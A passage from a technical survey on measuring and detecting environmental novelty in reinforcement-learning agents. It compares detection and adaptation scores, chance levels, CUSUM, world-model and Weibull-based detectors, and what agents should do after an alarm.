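| B, change 8 | 0.14 | undefined | 0.54 | 0.00 | 52.89 |
| A, change 18 | 0.35 | undefined | 0.44 | 0.04 | 31.59 |
| B, change 7 | 0.35 | undefined | 0.74 | 0.02 | 39.19 |

Agents A and B have the same accuracy and F1 on change 15, although A raised a false alarm in 16 per cent of trials and B in none. A never correctly detected change 1, yet its accuracy there is slightly higher than B's on change 8, which B detected in more than half of the trials. F1 is often undefined because precision is undefined in a trial without alarms.

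CDT also has a weakness, because a single alarm after the change is enough for a trial to count as correct. On change 8, B got 54 per cent of trials right, and in those it took about 53 of the 100 novel tasks to react. If the alarm had then stayed on, it would have covered about 25 per cent of all novel tasks. Recall was only 4 per cent, so the alarm probably stopped soon after it started. For such agents, Pinto and colleagues suggest a stricter measure that counts a trial only if the alarm stays on until the end.

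### Measuring the delay

Pinto and colleagues measure delay as the average number of instances to detect novelty (IDN). If $n_t$ is the number of novel tasks that pass before the first alarm, and $C$ is the set of correctly detected trials, then

$$\mathrm{IDN} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t \in C} n_t, \qquad \mathrm{DD} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t \in C} (n_t + 1)$$

Unlike IDN, NovPhy's detection delay (DD) counts the task on which the alarm sounds, so its best possible value is 1, compared with 0 for IDN. To compare results across the two, an evaluator has to subtract one task from DD or add one to IDN.

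Both versions average only over correct detections, so an agent can have a short delay even if it rarely detects the change. When gravity pulled upwards in NovPhy, Pig Shooter, an agent that only shoots at pigs, had a DD of 2.50, compared with 4.75 for Datalab. But Pig Shooter detected the change correctly in 1 per cent of trials, compared with 44 per cent for Datalab.

The alternative is to include failed trials in the average. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) reports that its Monopoly agent detected 73.8 per cent of novelties in an average of 5.86 steps. Every detection took one step, so averaging only the successes would give a delay of 1. The reported average is higher because it also counts the length of the games in which the agent missed the novelty, which works out at about 20 steps per miss. The combined figure is harder to manipulate,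 but it depends on how long the evaluator lets a failed trial run.

When counting starts also matters, because some changes, such as the swapped keys, stay hidden until the agent encounters them. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) therefore counts from the earliest time step at which the novelty is observable. Counting whole tasks from the change itself would penalize an agent for not having encountered the evidence yet. CDT has the same problem. Thai and colleagues' agent missed 20 per cent of one group of Monopoly novelties because, by chance, it never took the action that would have revealed them. Whether this should count against the agent depends on whether the evaluator expects it to explore.

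### What a random alarm would score

A CDT of 0.40 may look like a modest achievement, but an agent can reach it without any information. Suppose an alarm sounds on each task with probability $p$, independently of everything else, and a trial has between 1 and 40 normal tasks, all numbers being equally likely, followed by 40 novel ones. With $k$ normal tasks, the alarm stays silent before the change with probability $(1-p)^k$. The average over all possible values of $k$ is

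$$\frac{1}{40}\sum_{k=1}^{40}(1-p)^k = \frac{(1-p)\left[1-(1-p)^{40}\right]}{40p}$$

The probability of at least one alarm in the 40 novel tasks is $1-(1-p)^{40}$, and the expected CDT is the product of the two. For $p = 0.05$, $0.95^{40}$ is about 0.129, so

$$\mathrm{CDT} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.871}{40 \times 0.05} \times 0.871 \approx 0.414 \times 0.871 \approx 0.36$$

For $p = 0.03$, $0.97^{40}$ is about 0.296, and

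$$\mathrm{CDT} = \frac{0.97 \times 0.704}{40 \times 0.03} \times 0.704 \approx 0.569 \times 0.704 \approx 0.40$$

This is about the highest score a constant random alarm can get. A lower $p$ misses too many changes and a higher one causes too many false alarms.

On CDT alone, Datalab's 44 per cent under upward gravity is therefore barely better than chance. Its DD of 4.75 tasks makes the result more convincing. A random alarm with $p = 0.03$ has a DD of about 16.5 tasks. To match Datalab's DD, the alarm would need a $p$ of about 0.2, which would reduce its CDT to 0.10.

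The chance level also depends on the length of the trials. With Pinto and colleagues' 10 to 20 normal tasks and 100 novel ones, and the same assumption of equal likelihood, an alarm with $p = 0.02$ scores about 0.64, which is higher than B's 0.54 on change 8. But the random alarm would also sound too early in about a quarter of trials, and B never did, so B's alarms were not random. An evaluator should report CDT, WDT and delay along with the chance level for that trial design.

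Researchers working on brain-computer interfaces already do something like this. *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials* (2020) detects the brain signals that follow an error and scores the detections with almost the same rule as CDT, requiring no detection before the error and at least one within 1.5 seconds after it. It estimates the chance level by retraining the classifier 500 times on randomly shuffled labels. A simpler way to estimate chance for a novelty detector would be to score the alarms from each trial against the change point from another.

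At present an agent knows that every trial contains a change, so it can report one late in the trial with little risk. Adding trials in which nothing changes would make guessing less effective.

### Scoring adaptation

NovPhy's two adaptation scores need only the agent's own results. Let $s_i$ be the share of trials in which the agent passes the $i$-th novel task, $n$ the number of novel tasks and $m$ the number at the end that count as the final stretch. Asymptotic performance (AP) and the area under the success curve (AUS) are

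$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=n-m+1}^{n} s_i, \qquad \mathrm{AUS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

For its artificial agents, NovPhy uses $n = 40$ and $m = 20$. This choice of $m$ can hide a late recovery: an agent that fails the first 34 tasks and passes the rest gets an AP of only 0.3. AUS is lower when recovery is slow, but it combines the speed of recovery with the final level of performance. An agent that passes half of the tasks throughout has an AUS of 0.5, and so does one that fails the first 20 and passes the last 20.

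Pinto and colleagues compare the agent's performance with something else, such as the results of a baseline agent. Writing $P^A$ for the average performance of the tested agent in a trial and $P^B$ for that of the baseline, they define novelty reaction performance (NRP), its asymptotic version (ANRP) and its double-ended version (DNRP):

$$\mathrm{NRP} = \frac{P^A_{\text{post}}}{P^B_{\text{pre}} + P^A_{\text{post}}}, \qquad \mathrm{ANRP} = \frac{P^A_{\text{end}}}{P^B_{\text{end}} + P^A_{\text{end}}}, \qquad \mathrm{DNRP} = \frac{P^A_{\text{end}}}{P^A_{\text{start}} + P^A_{\text{end}}}$$

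"Pre" and "post" refer to all tasks before and after the change, and "start" and "end" refer to the first and last few novel tasks (ten of each in the experiment). The final score is the average over trials. ANRP and DNRP are zero if the agent's final performance is zero. A value of 0.5 means the two quantities are equal.

NRP compares an agent's performance on novel tasks with its performance on normal ones, so a hazard lowers the score and a bonus raises it even if the agent behaves perfectly. ANRP removes this effect by comparing the agent with a baseline agent on the same novel tasks, but the result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. DNRP measures only whether the agent improved after the change.

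Balloch and colleagues built a different set of scores into NovGrid:

- **Resilience** is the performance of the trained agent in the changed environment, without any adaptation, minus that of an agent acting at random.
- **One-shot adaptive performance** is the agent's performance after a single episode in the changed environment.
- **Adaptive efficiency** is the number of interactions the agent needs before its performance converges, so lower is better.
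- **Asymptotic adaptive performance** is the final level after convergence, again minus that of a random agent.

When the working key changed, the PPO agent had a resilience of 0.05 and a one-shot performance of 0.22, and converged to a reward of 0.8. The random agent always scored zero.

NovelGym measures much the same things and adds two measures. "Novelty impact" is the success rate before the change minus the success rate immediately after it. "Post-adaptation efficiency" is the average time per task before the change minus the average time after adaptation, which can show whether an agent has found a shortcut. By that definition, a positive value means the agent became faster. However, the results table in Goel and colleagues marks lower values as better and gives about −3 for the helpful chest, so it apparently uses the opposite sign.

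### Testing the scores on three curves

Applying these scores to invented results shows what they can distinguish. Suppose three agents each pass 80 per cent of normal tasks. After the change, the first stays at 80 per cent. The second drops to 20 per cent for ten tasks, rises to 50 per cent for the next ten and then returns to 80 per cent. The third drops to 20 per cent and stays there. The baseline agent passes 80 per cent before the change and 20 per cent after it, and a random agent passes none. For simplicity, each agent follows the same curve in every trial. The first agent is robust because its performance never drops.

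| Score | Never drops | Drops and recovers | Drops and stays down |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP (last 20 tasks) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| AUS | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| NRP | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| ANRP | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| DNRP | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Resilience | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One-shot performance | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Adaptive efficiency (tasks) | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Asymptotic adaptive performance | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
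| Novelty impact | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An agent whose performance never drops and an agent whose performance never recovers both get a DNRP of 0.5, because neither improves between the first ten novel tasks and the last ten. An agent that adapted during the first novel task would also score about 0.5. Pinto and colleagues recognize this and recommend reading DNRP alongside ANRP, which distinguishes success from failure in these cases.

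Even together, the two scores can't distinguish robustness from immediate adaptation. On change 15, agent B had an ANRP of 0.74 and a DNRP of about 0.5. Pinto and colleagues conclude that B had adapted to the change, but it was probably just more robust than the baseline. B took an average of about eight novel tasks to detect the change. If its performance had depended on that detection, it should have done worse on the first ten tasks than on the last ten, which would have pushed DNRP above 0.5. B's NRP of 0.12 shows that it was still doing badly, at roughly a seventh of the baseline's normal performance, so its high ANRP reflects how far the baseline had fallen.

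An evaluator can tell whether an agent was robust to a change or adapted to it by measuring the resilience of a frozen copy of the agent. The agent was robust if the frozen copy does as well as the original, and it must have adapted if the copy fails and the original succeeds.

Adaptive efficiency is misleading for an agent that never recovers. Its performance settles immediately at a bad level, so it appears to adapt as fast as possible. The evaluator can avoid this by requiring a minimum pass rate and recording "never" for agents that don't reach it. NovelGym's time to adapt has a related problem. For the chest, both ordinary learning agents have a time of exactly 24,000 steps with no variation. They had no loss to recover from, so Goel and colleagues trained them for a fixed period, and the figure is the length of that period rather than a measure of how quickly the agents adapted.

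For a general comparison, AP and AUS are probably the best starting point, because they don't depend on a baseline and AUS separates all three curves. The evaluator should also report the pass rate on normal tasks, since an AP of 0.4 is a full recovery for an agent that started at 0.4 but only a partial one for one that started at 0.8.

All of these scores count an unfinished task as a failure, even if the agent recognized the danger and stopped. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) adds a mission score that gives 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for an agent that detects the novelty and understands it well enough to justify aborting the mission. A similar score would be useful where a failed attempt causes damage.

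### One name, several formulas

Researchers who evaluate agents in Monopoly also report "NRP", but they calculate it differently. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, divide the agent's win rate after the change by the baseline's win rate before it. Thai and colleagues use the same kind of ratio with a fixed baseline of 65 per cent:

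$$\mathrm{NRP}_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{W_{\text{agent}}}{W_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Kejriwal and Thomas describe a third version, the size of the percentage change in an agent's own win rate.

Thai and colleagues' results on easy "action" novelties show how much the formula matters. Their agent scored about 142 per cent before the change and 152 per cent after it, for win rates of 92.0 and 98.7 per cent. The NRP would be about 7 per cent by Kejriwal and Thomas's method and about 0.60 by Pinto and colleagues' formula. Thai and colleagues' score can't exceed 154 per cent, which corresponds to winning every game. It can also stay above 100 per cent when performance drops. If the agent's win rate had fallen from 92 to 66 per cent, it would still have scored 102 per cent.

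"Resilience" is ambiguous too. One of the main resilience measures in *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) is recovery cost, the extra work an agent does to return to acceptable performance after a disruption, relative to the work that remained. An agent that fails at first and then recovers with little extra work would do well on that measure and badly on NovGrid's. In other cases, one measure has two names. The "novelty detection accuracy" in Gopalakrishnan and colleagues is the same as CDT and is unrelated to classifier accuracy.

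An evaluator can avoid most of this confusion by printing the formula next to each score and publishing the result and alarm signal for every task in every trial. Other researchers can then calculate whichever version of a score they need.

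## Detecting that something has changed

A detector combines a signal that stays fairly steady in the normal environment with a decision rule that raises an alarm when the signal changes enough. The choice of signal limits which changes the agent can detect, and the rule sets the balance between late alarms and false ones.

Researchers have tried four main kinds of signal: the agent's own results, errors in its predictions, distance from recorded normal behaviour, and contradictions of a set of rules. Much of this work appears under names other than "novelty detection". "Out-of-distribution detection" means looking for observations or transitions unlike those in training, and "change-point detection" means looking for the moment when a series of numbers starts to behave differently.

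### The agent's own results

The simplest detector needs only a record of passes and failures, and can compare the pass rate over the last ten tasks with the rate over the previous ten. For an agent that normally passes 80 per cent of tasks, the standard deviation of the difference is about 18 percentage points, so an alarm set at three standard deviations goes off only if the pass rate drops by about 54 points. The alarm also has to go off before 20 tasks have passed since the change, because by then both windows contain only novel tasks and the difference disappears.

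If the normal pass rate is known from training, the detector can compare the last ten tasks with that rate instead. The standard deviation is then about 13 points, and a drop of 38 points is enough to set off the alarm. But if the test tasks are harder than the training tasks, the known rate will be too high and the alarm will go off without any novelty.

Both methods ignore everything outside their windows. The cumulative sum (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations for as long as they keep coming. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, write its one-sided form as

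$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

Here $e_t$ is the latest value of the signal, $\nu$ is its normal average, and $k$ is an allowance that stops ordinary fluctuations from adding up. The alarm sounds when $g_t$ reaches a threshold $h$.

Suppose $e_t$ is 1 for a failed task and 0 for a pass. With $\nu = 0.2$ and $k = 0.3$, each failure adds 0.5 to the sum and each pass subtracts 0.5, down to a minimum of zero. An agent fails the third, seventh and eighth of ten normal tasks, so the sum runs 0, 0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0. Then the environment changes and the agent fails every one of the next six tasks except the third, so the sum runs 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2. With $h = 1$, the alarm goes off falsely on the eighth normal task. With $h = 1.5$, it goes off on the fifth novel task, and with $h = 2$ on the sixth.

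Treating the sum as a random walk gives the averages for an agent with a normal pass rate of 80 per cent:

| Threshold $h$ | Normal tasks before a false alarm | Chance of a false alarm in 20 normal tasks | Delay if the pass rate falls to 20% | Delay if it falls to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30 | 49% | 2.8 tasks | 4.4 tasks |
| 1.5 | 135 | 13% | 4.5 tasks | 8.0 tasks |
| 2.0 | 560 | 3% | 6.1 tasks | 12.0 tasks |
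| 2.5 | 2,265 | under 1% | 7.8 tasks | 16.3 tasks |
| 3.0 | 9,090 | under 1% | 9.4 tasks | 20.9 tasks |

Each step up makes false alarms at least four times rarer and, for the larger drop, adds less than two tasks to the delay. This trade-off is good when the change is severe but much worse when it is mild. If the pass rate falls only to 60 per cent, a detector with $h = 2$ needs about 41 tasks on average to detect the change, which is longer than the novel phase of a NovPhy trial. A smaller $k$ would shorten this delay but cause more false alarms.

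Setting a threshold for CUSUM requires no examples of novelty. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) ran CUSUM on held-out normal episodes, recorded the highest value in each, and chose the threshold that only 1 per cent of such episodes would exceed.

A detector of this kind misses any change that doesn't affect the score, and it can react only after the agent has started to fail. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* rejects falling reward as a signal partly because of this delay, since in a dangerous setting the agent may be unable to recover from the first bad result. Rewards can also be so infrequent that the agent takes many actions before the detector has anything to compare.

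The one-sided sum also misses improvements, because it stays near zero when the pass rate rises. A second sum that counts in the other direction would help, except when the agent already passes nearly every task and only becomes faster, as with NovelGym's helpful chest.

### Errors in the agent's predictions

An agent with a world model can check for change at every step. It predicts the next observation, acts, and compares the prediction with what happened. In the grid with swapped keys, the model predicts that the yellow key will open the door. The door stays shut, so the agent can detect the error on the first attempt, well before the task ends in failure.

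One widely used version is the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM). Several neural networks each predict a distribution over the next state. The detector draws samples from every network and uses the smallest squared error as its score:

$$z_t = \min_{m,k} \left\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}^{(m,k)}_{t+1} \right\rVert^2$$

Here $m$ indexes the networks and $k$ the samples. Taking the minimum makes the score high only if none of the sampled outcomes resembles the real one. For example, if a door normally opens half the time, neither opening nor staying shut should cause an alarm.

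PEDM still needs a threshold, and a developer who tunes one is guessing how large the novelty will be. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* replaces the threshold with a comparison between quantities that the world model already computes. The model is DreamerV2, which compresses each image $x_t$ and a summary of the history $h_t$ into a latent state $z_t$, a compact internal description of the situation. The detector measures differences between probability distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

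$$KL[P \,\|\, Q] = \sum_z P(z) \log \frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows when $P$ gives high probability to outcomes that $Q$ considers unlikely. An observation counts as normal as long as

$$KL[p(z_t|h_t,x_t) \,\|\, p(z_t|h_t)] \;\le\; KL[p(z_t|h_t,x_t) \,\|\, p(z_t|h_0)] - KL[p(z_t|h_t,x_t) \,\|\, p(z_t|h_0,x_t)]$$

where $h_0$ is an empty history. Every term starts from the model's full estimate, which uses both the history and the image. The left side is the surprise, meaning how far the full estimate is from what the history alone predicted. The right side is how much closer the image alone gets to the full estimate than a guess based on nothing.

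Some invented numbers show how the inequality can fail. On a normal step, the surprise might be 2, with the blank guess 30 away from the full estimate and the image-only estimate 8 away. Since $2 \le 30 - 8$, there is no alarm. When the yellow key fails, the model predicts an open door from the history but the image shows a closed one, so the surprise jumps to 25. The unfamiliar combination also moves the image-only estimate further from the full one, say to 12. Now $25 > 30 - 12$, so the alarm sounds. If the image-only estimate becomes worse than the blank guess, the right side is negative and the alarm is certain, because the surprise is a KL divergence and can't be negative.

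The rule has no setting to tune, but it is a regularity observed in trained models and does not guarantee a particular false-alarm rate. The researchers tested it in MiniGrid (simple grid worlds), four Atari games and the DeepMind Control Suite (simulated bodies with joints). They trained each agent in the normal environment, froze its policy, and ran 300 episodes in each changed environment. They compared the rule with two detectors whose thresholds they tuned for each environment. RIQN predicts future observations with an ensemble of recurrent networks and applies CUSUM to the errors. PP-Mare compares the images that the world model reconstructs before and after it receives the real observation.

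The bound's false-positive rate was at most 1 per cent in every normal environment. RIQN averaged 31 per cent in Atari and 28 per cent in the Control Suite. The average delays, in time steps from the moment the novelty became observable, varied far more:

| Environment and change | KL bound | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, teleporting | 0.01 or less | 0.08 | 6.29 |
| Freeway, invisible cars | 0.01 or less | 2.33 | 2.87 |
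| Seaquest, gravity | 45.8 | 24.1 | 157.3 |
| Boxing, one arm | 52.6 | 22.5 | 347.5 |
| CartPole, slight sensor noise | 24.1 | 61.3 | 3.67 |
| Quadruped, high damping | 112.9 | 52.9 | 103.0 |

RIQN's quick reaction in CartPole is less impressive than it looks, since its false-positive rate there reached 68 per cent. The damping result is bad for everyone. The study also reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random novel step scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing. For the damped quadruped, no method did better than 0.51. Damping changes how the joints move without making any single image look strange, which may be why. (The AUC figures for the bound use only its left side, so they don't measure the complete rule.)

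Prediction errors can also come from gaps in training rather than novelty. In one test, researchers disabled the goal in a grid where the agent had always walked from left to right. The agent continued past the goal, turned round, and raised a false alarm when it saw the back of an open door, which it had rarely seen in training. Only 49 per cent of its classifications were correct. Training the agent from both sides of the door raised this to 91 per cent.

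The KL bound compares latent states, not rewards. If the green square stopped giving a reward but looked the same, the bound would still hold. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) therefore tracks two errors, one for observations and one for reward, each averaged over predictions up to 15 steps ahead. It detects a change when either error moves more than three standard deviations from its running average. The reward error is an absolute difference, so the detector can also catch unexpectedly high rewards.

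Averaging the prediction error over all variables can hide a change that affects only some of them. Domberg and Schildbach put socks on the rear wheels of a model car, which then slipped in corners and lost about 20 per cent of its reward. The observation error, averaged over all the variables, hardly changed, although the prediction error for one variable, the car's angular velocity, showed a clear peak.

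Noise that the model never learned to predict can hide a change completely. Nasvytis and colleagues added random noise to the observations, then made each noise value depend on earlier ones while keeping the noise's strength constant. A smudge on a camera lens has a similar effect because it produces a run of related errors. For a model that predicts one step ahead, the noise is about as unpredictable after the change as before. In the simplest of these tests, PEDM had an AUC of about 0.51. Their own detector, DEXTER, computes hundreds of statistics over windows of ten steps, and it reached 0.89 and 0.83 on two versions of the change. On severe changes of the usual kind in CartPole, PEDM did better, scoring 0.90 to 1.00 compared with 0.55 to 0.71 for DEXTER.

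### Distance from recorded normal behaviour

Monitoring every variable separately would have revealed the socks, but it creates a new problem. If 64 independent variables follow a normal distribution, and each one triggers an alarm beyond three standard deviations, at least one will do so on about 16 per cent of ordinary steps. Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*, faced this with an agent that balances a pole while balls fly around the arena. Their WOW-agent works as follows:

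1. It records 64 quantities over the first 40 steps of 3,000 normal runs: 34 describe starting positions, nine describe velocities, and 21 are errors in the agent's simulated predictions.
2. For each quantity it takes the 100 most extreme values and fits a Weibull distribution to them.
3. During a test it converts each new value into a probability of being abnormal and adds up the 64 probabilities at every step.
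4. After each episode it compares the distribution of these sums with that of normal episodes, using KL divergence.
5. It accumulates the evidence over episodes, which smooths out the effect of an occasional collision.

The choice of distribution comes from extreme-value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample can follow only three kinds of distribution, whatever the individual values look like. For quantities with a limit, the right kind is the Weibull. An evaluator therefore doesn't need to know how pole angles are distributed in order to judge whether one is extreme. With location $\mu$, scale $\sigma$ and shape $\xi$, the threshold for calling a value novel with probability $p$ is

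$$\delta = \mu + \sigma\left(-\ln(1-p)\right)^{1/\xi}$$

For $\mu = 2$, $\sigma = 0.5$, $\xi = 2$ and $p = 0.99$, this gives about 3.07. Boult and colleagues acknowledge that some of their quantities, such as velocity, have no obvious limit and that another distribution might fit them better.

A separate team designed the changes and kept them hidden. It ran 30 tests at each of three difficulty levels for four types of change:

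| Type of change | Detected | Average delay in episodes | Tests with performance close to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or altered balls | 100% | 3.8 | 93% |
| Balls that move differently | 100% | 8.6 | 46% |
| Relations, such as floor tilt or friction | 3% | not meaningful | 99% |
| Interactions between balls | 1% | not meaningful | 98% |

There were no false alarms with the Weibull distribution. When Boult and colleagues replaced it with a normal distribution, every trial had at least one. Ignoring values within three standard deviations reduced the share of trials with false alarms to 28 per cent for the new balls and 23 per cent for the new movements. They attribute the false alarms to some quantities producing extreme values far more often than a normal distribution predicts.

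The first row is the strongest evidence that a detector can catch changes that don't affect the score. A pass-rate monitor would have missed most of them. The last two rows show how much detection depends on what the developers chose to record. The agent couldn't restore the simulator's state exactly, so its predictions were always slightly wrong, and that error probably hid modest changes in friction or tilt. It also merged the data for all the balls into shared minimum and maximum values, which removed most traces of how one ball affected another. A change in the reward alone would also go undetected unless it altered one of the recorded quantities.

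### Contradictions of a rule

A symbolic model stores an agent's knowledge as explicit rules, such as "if the agent faces the door and carries the yellow key, using the key opens the door". WorldCloner, a system that Balloch describes, learns such rules from experience. Each rule has preconditions, which are ranges of values such as the positions where the rule applies. If the agent sees the same effect just outside the range, WorldCloner widens the range. If the preconditions hold but the effect is different, the new transition contradicts the rule, so WorldCloner splits the old rule to exclude the exception and adds a new rule for the new outcome.

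Once the rules have settled, a collision is a very direct sign of change. In a world without randomness, one collision is enough, which is consistent with the Monopoly agent that took a single step for every novelty it detected. Unlike a fall in the pass rate, a collision also identifies the rule that failed. If the key sometimes jams, though, the agent has to count failures and again balance delay against false alarms.

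An observation can contradict a rule only about something the rule describes. A grid model that doesn't include friction can't represent a slippery floor, and a rule that predicts the next state but not the reward is still correct when the reward improves.

All four kinds of signal can also miss a change if the agent never encounters its effects. In another NovGrid change, lava that used to end the task becomes safe to walk on but looks the same as before. A well-trained agent never steps on lava, so nothing contradicts its rules, its predictions stay accurate and its pass rate stays level, even though it could now take a shortcut across the lava.

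### Probing and guarantees

If a change affects only actions the agent no longer takes, the agent has to try them again to detect it. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) schedules such trials. Most episodes run as usual, but at regular intervals the agent spends a whole episode choosing actions at random. The results of these episodes go only to the detector, not to the learning algorithm. For every combination of state, action and step, the detector keeps one record of rewards and one for each possible next state. It tests each record for a shift in its average. If any test finds a shift, the method restarts learning from scratch and clears the records.

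This design comes with a mathematical guarantee about dynamic regret, the total return lost compared with the best policy for each episode. For $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode, $T$ episodes and $N_T$ changes, the regret grows as

$$\tilde{\mathcal{O}}\left(\sqrt{SAH^3 N_T T}\right)$$

and Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. The detector's delay has to grow no faster than $\log(T/(\delta_D \delta_F))$, where $\delta_D$ is the permitted chance of a late alarm and $\delta_F$ that of a false one. The CUSUM table has the same pattern: dividing the false-alarm rate by four adds a roughly constant amount to the delay.

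The proof's conditions are demanding. Random actions must reach every state with at least some minimum probability $p_m$, and the changes must be far enough apart. Suppose there are four actions, $p_m$ is 0.05 and one episode in ten is a probe. Each probe samples a given combination of state and action with a probability of at least 0.0125, so in the worst case ten samples take about 8,000 episodes. A trial with 40 novel tasks would end long before that. In practice the method may need less. It earned more reward than the competing methods on all ten benchmarks with sudden changes, even though almost all of those benchmarks violated the proof's conditions.

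Even so, a proof is weak evidence that a detector will be useful in practice. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that MASTER, the leading earlier method with comparable guarantees, would need more than $10^{19}$ episodes before it could signal a change. They also found an error in its proof that they believe is irreparable.

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector with a guaranteed minimum detection rate of $1-\delta$. Its five networks reconstruct each new state from the previous one. The detector sets its alarm threshold so that a fraction $\delta$ of the errors from normal transitions fall below it. With $\delta = 0.05$ and one network, 95 per cent of normal transitions therefore trigger an alarm. Requiring all five networks to agree reduces the number of false alarms, but Prashant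 and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms.

The argument also has a gap. The calibration data contain no novelty, so the claimed rate holds only if novel transitions produce errors at least as large as normal ones. The changed noise pattern in Nasvytis and colleagues' tests suggests that they may not always do so. The detector still performed well in four simulated environments, with AUCs of 0.73 to 0.81 on changed dynamics, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM and DEXTER.

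For evaluators, the most useful idea from this theoretical work may be the distinction that *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) draws between two causes of late alarms. In the paper's setting of repeated choices between options, an alarm can be late because the agent collected too few observations of what had changed, or because the detector failed despite having enough. More exploration helps in the first case, and a better detector helps in the second.

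### Are the benchmarks too easy?

Nasvytis and colleagues argue that most tests add noise that is independent from one step to the next, which a detector can recognize from a single step. A later result supports this argument. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) reduced DEXTER's hundreds of statistics to two: the average of recent values and the similarity of the latest value to the others in the window. The small detector matched or beat the large ones on standard tests, gained about five percentage points of accuracy on average, and used about 600 times less computing. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that many anomalies leave similar traces in an agent's behaviour. The result could equally mean that the standard tests mostly contain changes that a simple average reveals.

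Mittag and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. For noisy, missing and scrambled sensor readings, the best detector had an AUC of at least 0.998, so these faults are now too easy to distinguish good detectors from excellent ones. Delayed readings were much harder to detect, with a best AUC of 0.70. The hardest fault, with a best AUC of 0.64, exaggerated the craft's movement only when the main engine fired. These results come from one environment and one trained agent, and they depend heavily on the severity of the fault. PEDM's AUC for a general change in the dynamics rose from 0.61 to 0.93 as the change grew.

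A detector with a high AUC can also be slow to raise an alarm. PEDM had the best average AUC, 0.87, but took 272 of a possible 334 steps to react because its threshold was the highest score seen in normal validation data. A detector using simple statistics over a moving window had an AUC of 0.84 and took 49 steps. CUSUM should suit lasting changes because it accumulates a signal over time, but its AUC averaged 0.50, no better than guessing, possibly because the signal carried little information.

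One detector, which measured how quickly similar trajectories drift apart, barely distinguished faulty episodes from normal ones, although it first appeared to work. It had an AUC of 0.90 when Mittag and colleagues compared steps after the fault with steps before it, but its score also rose towards the end of normal episodes. When they compared faulty and normal episodes at the same time step, the AUC fell to 0.54. Trials in which nothing changes would reveal this problem, and they also discourage guessing.

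### What an alarm is for

An alarm is useful only if the agent can act on it, whether by relearning, switching to a safer fallback such as parking the car, or stopping and calling for help. Domberg and Schildbach contrast an inspection robot in a factory with a rover on another planet. If the inspection robot damages a joint, it may need to relearn just enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, since further experiments could hurt people or equipment. The rover has no mechanic, so it must keep trying. Relearning therefore makes sense when mistakes are tolerable and the change is likely to last, while calling for help makes sense when a person is available and trial and error is dangerous.

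The cost of a false alarm depends on the kind of agent:

- A heuristic agent with no alternative rules loses nothing, because it carries on as before. If it switches to a cautious fallback, it loses some performance until it switches back.
- A frozen agent can't relearn, so its alarm is only good for stopping or handing over control. A false one costs an interruption and some of the operator's trust.
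- An online agent that starts training on normal tasks wastes computing and may explore needlessly, but it keeps most of its skill. If the alarm restarts learning from scratch, as in DARLING, one mistake throws away everything the agent has learned.
- An adaptive agent may replace behaviour that was working. Keeping a copy of the old policy would make this reversible.

The choice of detection threshold should depend as much on how rare real changes are as on the harm each mistake does. In a test, a change arrives after perhaps 20 tasks, and a CUSUM threshold of 2 gives a false alarm in 3 per cent of trials. If the same agent worked where the rules changed once in 10,000 tasks, it would raise about 18 false alarms for every real change. Raising the threshold to 3 would reduce this to about one, but the agent would detect a severe change about three tasks later. Where waiting is dangerous,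 two thresholds may work better than one. The lower would trigger a minor, reversible action, such as slowing down or trying the yellow key again, and the higher would trigger relearning.

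## Agents that do not learn after deployment: written rules and frozen policies

A novelty alarm is of little use to heuristic and frozen agents, because their rules and networks do not change during a trial. Given the same observation and memory, such an agent makes the same choice on the fortieth novel task as on the first. Its rules or network must already contain whatever it needs after the change.

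Many real systems do not learn after deployment. In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) keep their agents fixed because updating a system in the field may be impossible or too slow.

### What a written rule takes for granted

A simple heuristic agent for the grid with the locked door might have four rules:

1. If the door is open, walk to the green square.
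2. If the yellow key is in hand and the door is adjacent, use the key.
3. If the yellow key is in hand, walk to the door.
4. Otherwise, fetch the yellow key.

At every step the agent goes down the list and acts on the first rule whose condition holds. It can handle some changes without detecting them. If the yellow key starts in another room, rule 4 still works as long as "fetch" plans a route from the current map. If the door is already open, rule 1 applies at once and the agent doesn't fetch the key.

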